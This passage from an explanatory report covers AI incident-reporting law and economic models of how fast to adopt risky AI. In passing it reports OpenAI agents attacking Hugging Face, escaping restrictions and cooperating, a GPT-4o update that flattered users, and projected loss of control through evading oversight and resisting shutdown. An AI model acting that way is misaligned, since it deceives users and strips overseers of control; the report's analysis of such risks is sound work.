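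The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The attack on Hugging Face would probably qualify, which makes the European rules more useful for this kind of failure. But the Act defines a serious incident by the harm it has caused, such as a death or serious damage to property, which excludes many near misses.

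Neither law creates an equivalent of the NTSB, whose investigators can demand a company's records and publish what they find. METR did something similar after the Hugging Face attack, but had no legal right to the evidence. The laws also don't ensure that rivals hear about failures quickly. California's office will publish only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027, by which time a company may have trained several new models with the same fault.

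AI companies have one reason for secrecy that airlines mostly lack, which is that a detailed account of how an agent broke into a system could help someone else do the same. This is a reason to share the details confidentially. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so confidential sharing should be easier to organise than a reporting system for every pilot in the country. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up by early 2027 could run it, if the companies are willing to tell their rivals about near misses that nobody else has noticed.

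## How large an AI failure can be, and whether that favours delay

A company can take its time learning from its failures if each one is small, but if the next might be far larger than the last, the company may have to prevent it without having learned from one like it. The harm an AI failure does depends mostly on four things: how many people use the same model, whether its errors affect them all at once, how fast it acts compared with the people overseeing it, and whether anyone can undo the result.

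### What makes a failure large

A more capable model doesn't automatically cause larger failures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review with contributions from more than 100 experts, says a model's social impact also depends on "how and where systems are deployed", according to Computer Weekly. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT when OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. If, hypothetically, bad advice had seriously harmed one in 100,000 of them, that would have been 5,000 people. The true number is unknown, but a rare fault in a widely used model can hurt more people than a common fault in a model few people use.

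A correlated failure is the same fault appearing in many places at once because they rely on the same system. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use AI to schedule operations, and each hospital's tool has a 1 per cent chance of breaking down in any week. If the hospitals use unrelated tools, about ten will have a breakdown in a typical week, and the chance of more than 30 is below one in a million. If they all use one tool, which works everywhere or nowhere, no hospital will have a breakdown in 99 weeks out of 100, and all 1,000 will have one in the remaining week. The average is ten a week either way, but a country able to help 30 hospitals at a time would almost never be overwhelmed if the tools were unrelated, and would be overwhelmed every time a shared tool broke down.

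Correlation also removes the warning that Wildavsky expected from a technology's first few users, because everyone's copy can fail in the same week.

An advantage of a shared system is that one repair reaches every user. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o for all its users in about a day, and Waymo updated its whole fleet after two of its cars hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. Both companies corrected these correlated failures quickly. A more frightening correlated failure, in which one AI fault disables hospitals or banks across a country, is still a projection, based partly on what worms did to Windows computers in the 2000s.

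The harm from a fast system depends on how long people take to notice a failure as well as how long they take to stop it. Suppose an agent damages one file a minute, and its overseers need a week to notice and 35 seconds to shut it down. It will damage about 10,000 files, and a faster off switch would save one at most. OpenAI's newer control system can stop a research model in 35 seconds, but the company took nine days from the start of the attack on Hugging Face to discover that its own agents were responsible. Agents could make failures harder to contain because they work with more autonomy and leave people less chance to intervene before the harm is done, according to the international report as summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

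People can often undo only part of a failure, as with GPT-4o's flattery and with models that anyone can download. The economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) write in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* that once secondary schools have built their teaching around language models, it may be impossible to remove them, even if it becomes clear that pupils are learning less. This is also a projection, but it shows that a failure can become irreversible without a dramatic event.

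### Harms observed and harms projected

The international report appeared in February 2026. The Australian government's summary, *International AI safety report 2026* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources), lists growing evidence of real-world harm, including criminals' use of AI in cyberattacks and systems that give misleading information. The evidence about jobs is more mixed. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, overall employment may not be falling, but demand for beginners in creative professions is. These harms matter to the people who suffer them, but society as a whole can survive them and respond.

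Loss of control is mostly a projection. The international report says it could happen if systems become able to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist attempts to shut them down. According to Inside Privacy, the report says that current systems may show early signs of such behaviour but are not yet very good at it, and that experts disagree widely about how likely the worst outcomes are. The report came out before the summer, when OpenAI's agents showed that they could escape their restrictions and work together. Those incidents make evasion harder to dismiss, but they are weaker evidence of whether an AI could defeat a determined effort to shut it down.

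Estimates of the danger differ greatly. Acemoglu and Lensman cite a 2022 survey of AI experts in which the median estimate of existential risk was about 10 per cent. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses an AI Futures Project example in which the chance of an irreversible loss of control is 75 per cent. Neither figure is a measurement, and the two are not directly comparable because the second assumes that a company races at full speed and takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every mental task.

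### Adding ruin to the ten-period example

In the earlier example, a person with ten periods of work ahead could expect a total of 62.9 if she tried a new method once, and 50 if she never did. The worst that could happen was one poor period. Suppose now that the trial has a probability *r* of ending everything, leaving her with nothing and costing other people *L*. Counting everyone, the trial is worth making only if

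(1 − *r*) × 62.9 − *r* × *L* > 50, or *r* < 12.9 / (62.9 + *L*).

An experimenter can accept a risk of up to about 20 per cent if nobody else would lose anything. If others would lose 1,000, the limit falls to about 1.2 per cent, and if they would lose 10,000, to about 0.13 per cent. An experimenter who ignores other people's losses will accept up to about 20 per cent in all three cases.

Without the risk of ruin, a longer future made trying much more attractive, because a success would keep bringing benefits. When ruin is possible, a longer future hardly helps, because she has more to lose as well as more to gain. Over *n* periods, trying once yields 6.5*n* − 2.1 on average if there is no ruin, and never trying yields 5*n*. Even when *L* is zero, the highest acceptable risk of ruin rises only from 20.5 per cent with ten periods to 22.8 per cent with a hundred, and it never passes 23.1 per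 cent.

In the same example, delay makes sense only if it lowers the risk of ruin enough. With no such risk, using the known method for one period and then trying the new one gives her an expected 5 + 56.4 = 61.4, which is 1.5 less than trying it immediately. If trying immediately carries a 10 per cent risk of ruin and *L* is zero, it yields 0.9 × 62.9 ≈ 56.6. Waiting beats that only if the risk falls below about 8.5 per cent in the meantime. If the risk stays at 10 per cent, she loses part of the benefit by waiting and is no safer.

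The example leaves out a good deal:

- Nobody knows *r*, and it isn't a fixed property of the technology. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that it also depends on market structure, resources and institutions.
- *L* counts what other people lose from ruin but not what they gain from success, such as better medicines. For human extinction, it may be impossible to choose a sensible finite number.
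- Every unit of benefit counts equally, although extra income usually matters less to people who are already rich.
- There is only one trial, whereas AI companies keep releasing new systems.
- The known method is perfectly safe, so a person who never tries anything new faces no danger.

The example also doesn't explain why waiting would reduce the risk. Economists have modelled several of these omitted factors, and whether they favour delay depends largely on which factors they include.

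### If time reveals the danger

Acemoglu and Lensman imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to how powerful the technology has become, and some can't switch back.

Their key assumption is that people learn about the danger as time passes, however few sectors use the technology. In their illustration, there is a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming, and if one is, it arrives after 20 years on average. By Bayes' rule, 20 years without a disaster should reduce that chance to about 8 per cent, and 40 years should reduce it to about 3 per cent.

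Waiting provides this information without exposing anyone to the risk, so the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage. Adoption usually speeds up as a disaster comes to seem less likely. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back, and that damage would be one to five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

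When the potential damage is large, a technology that improves faster should, counterintuitively, spread more slowly. The faster it improves, the more damage it can do if it proves harmful. Fast growth also gives the distant future more weight in the calculation, so a few years' delay loses relatively little. In sectors where the damage from a disaster would be less than the value of what the technology produces, faster growth favours faster adoption, though adoption should still be gradual.

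Firms bear only part of the damage they cause, so they adopt the technology too early, like the experimenter who ignores *L*. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that a regulator could let the less dangerous sectors adopt it freely and make the most dangerous ones wait until it has a longer record. They admit that doing this well requires some idea of which sectors are dangerous.

The weakest part of the model is probably its assumption that any disaster would be obvious when it happened, so a year with no visible disaster is reassuring. X-ray specialists had such years before anyone counted their deaths from leukaemia. Gradual adoption also doesn't protect against a failure during a developer's own tests, as Narayanan and Kapoor found when they relied on it.

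### If only use reveals the danger

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that the case for waiting depends on how people learn about AI's harms. His model has two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance that people discover this in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses it, so nobody learns anything by waiting.

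Suppose, to use invented numbers, that AI yields a benefit of 1 in each period when everyone uses it, and that there is a 35 per cent chance it also does 3 worth of harm in each period. Over a single period it isn't worth using, because the expected net benefit is 1 − 0.35 × 3 = −0.05. But if everyone uses it in the first period, they will find out whether it is harmful and can stop if it is. The expected total over two periods is then −0.05 + 0.65 × 1 = 0.60, so full adoption is the best choice despite the small expected loss in the first period.

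If they can't stop once they have started, full adoption yields −0.10. Starting with about half of the economy yields about 0.10 in total, because it has an even chance of exposing any harm and limits how much of that harm they are stuck with.

If laboratory testing, rather than use, has a 50% chance of detecting the harm during the first period, the best choice is to wait, and then adopt AI only if testing has found nothing. The table gives the best first step in each case and its expected total over both periods.

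| How people learn | They can stop later | They can't stop later |
|---|---|---|
| Only from use | Everyone adopts now: 0.60 | About half adopt now: 0.10 |
| Only from a laboratory | Everyone waits: 0.30 | Everyone waits: 0.30 |

The benefits, the harms and the odds are the same throughout. In his more general version, Gans finds that learning from use favours faster adoption if people can reverse it. If they can't, the prospect of learning makes an optimist more cautious, while a pessimist who would otherwise have refused may accept a limited trial.

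The harm determines which row of the table applies. Gans thinks laboratories work well for products such as drugs and building materials, which behave in use much as they did in the test, but less well when the harm depends on how people respond. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use. OpenAI's experience with the misuse of GPT-3 fits this.

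Acemoglu and Lensman use schools as an example of a choice that people can't reverse, while Gans uses them as an example of a harm that people can discover only by using the technology. If both are right, some schools should try AI before the rest commit to it. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans prefers more small experiments to a pause, while people can still limit the damage.

Gans's model assumes that people who discover a harm will act on it, which the history of organisations gives some reason to doubt. It also assumes that there is always a second period, so it doesn't apply to a first critical try. In a separate paper, Gans finds that making developers pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them beforehand, though the best policy depends on how large the harm could be compared with the benefits. This finding has a similar limit, because liability requires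 a victim who can sue and a company that can afford to pay.

### How much risk growth could justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Jones (2023) asks how large a risk of extinction people should accept to become much richer. In his simpler model, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year, and each year of using it carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. People choose how many years to use it.

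To compare the two, Jones values human life in terms of consumption. Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, and a year's consumption is about $40,000, so he values a year of life at six years' consumption. A 1 per cent risk of extinction is therefore as bad as losing 6 per cent of consumption. That is less than the 10 per cent that AI adds, so people should go ahead. If the risk were 2 per cent, the loss would be equivalent to 12 per cent, and they should stop at once.

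As people grow richer, they value staying alive more highly compared with further consumption. In the 1 per cent case, they should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its appeal. Jones compares two standard assumptions:

- With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. People should then use AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction.
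- With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, wellbeing has a ceiling that no amount of wealth can pass. People should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have taken a 4 per cent risk.

Economists commonly use both assumptions, which usually causes no problems because their questions don't involve 55-fold increases in income. Jones says his yearly risks are completely made up, so neither answer is a recommendation.

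His second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble and adds the possibility that AI helps people live longer. With risk aversion of 2, people should accept an extinction risk of up to 4.9 per cent for 10 per cent growth. Even an AI that made everyone infinitely rich would justify a risk of only 7.1 per cent, because wellbeing has a ceiling in the model. But if AI brought 10 per cent growth and also halved the death rate, the limit would rise to 29 per cent, because extra years of life make up for the years that extinction might take away much better than extra wealth does. For example, someone who expects to live 100 years gets the same number of years on average from a coin toss between dying now and living to 200.

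In Jones's model, whether caring more about future generations favours caution depends on the benefits of AI. If AI brings only wealth, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk of extinction. If it also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can exceed 90 per cent, because so many future people would live longer. Readers who find that conclusion absurd have good reason to question how the model values extinction. It treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, and Jones acknowledges that many people disagree.

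He also leaves out safety research, but notes that if it could reduce the risk, it might be best to delay AI until further research could reduce the risk no more. People would then be choosing between AI now and AI later, rather than between AI and no AI, so a large potential benefit would no longer be a reason to hurry. The results of adding pauses to his model have been fragile. Houlden, who extended the model in *'The AI Dilemma': An Extension for EAs*, reported in August 2025 that the original code contained an error and that some pauses were optimal once it was corrected.

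Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. If the danger is spread over 20 years, that could justify spending 5 per cent of national income annually on reducing it, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the scenarios he considers, at least 1 per cent is justified even if future generations are given no weight. This conclusion is compatible with many views about delay, since people who want to move quickly also have reason to reduce the risk.

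### Whether waiting is safe

All of these models treat life without the new technology as free of catastrophic risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that life already carries such risk if dangerous technologies exist. Progress can then reduce risk by producing better defences sooner and by making society rich enough to spend more on safety. They find that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may well be high.

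Their argument separates the risk of living with existing technology from the risk of developing the next one. Suppose ten dangerous steps lie between a society and safety. Existing technology carries a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe each year. Taking one step a year adds another 1 per cent, and this second risk rises with the square of the speed. Adding up the yearly risks, which slightly overstates the total, gives:

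- One step a year: ten years at 2 per cent, or 20 per cent.
- Two steps a year: five years at 5 per cent, or 25 per cent.
- One step every two years: 20 years at 1.25 per cent, or 25 per cent.

Here society can move too slowly as well as too fast. If hurrying did not make each step more dangerous, the ten steps would carry the same total risk at any speed, and going faster would always be safer because people would spend less time exposed to the existing danger. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes a passage in which Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that faster growth raises the risk of development when the danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. Such a rise seems likely for AI, since a company that hurries has less time to study each model before training its successor.

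A regulator doesn't know the best speed in advance and usually knows less than the company. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model learning both from use and from the passage of time. In their model, a company can't scale a technology back after expanding it, and it is more willing to take risks than society is, because it may gain more from success or suffer less from failure. They show that the regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping how far the technology may expand in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives.

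The cap works because the company wants to go faster than society does. If the company chooses to stay below the cap, it has probably seen a reason for caution, and society benefits from that caution too. A fixed pause would not respond to new evidence like this. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and had taught people a great deal. They wrote that in June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The attack is the kind of evidence that should lower the cap, although it doesn't refute them, since it injured nobody.

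Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say where the limit should be. Gan tries to work this out for a company developing very advanced AI. He asks whether a regulator could promise both to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe near 1 per cent and to delay development by no more than a year, so that a rival would not catch up. Without new safety research, the final model in his scenario would carry 57 times the permitted risk, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. With all of the company's computing power, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research were less than 57 per cent as productive as he assumes, no policy could keep both promises.

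The policy that Gan examines most closely puts safety research first and then repeats the original development schedule. The company can do this because its computing power quadruples every year. If it starts a year late, it needs only an eighth of its computers, instead of half, to develop AI at the original pace, and can use many of the others for safety. Even if safety research were only just productive enough for this policy to keep both promises, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 per cent to 8 per cent. Customers would lose 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years, including all of the value in the first two years.

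Gan takes his main inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgments, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so the fall from 75 to 8 per cent is not a forecast. His model also omits the rival's behaviour. His more dependable point is that if a company stops developing new models during a delay and uses all its computers to serve customers, people spend more months exposed to the existing model, and the next one is no safer when development resumes.
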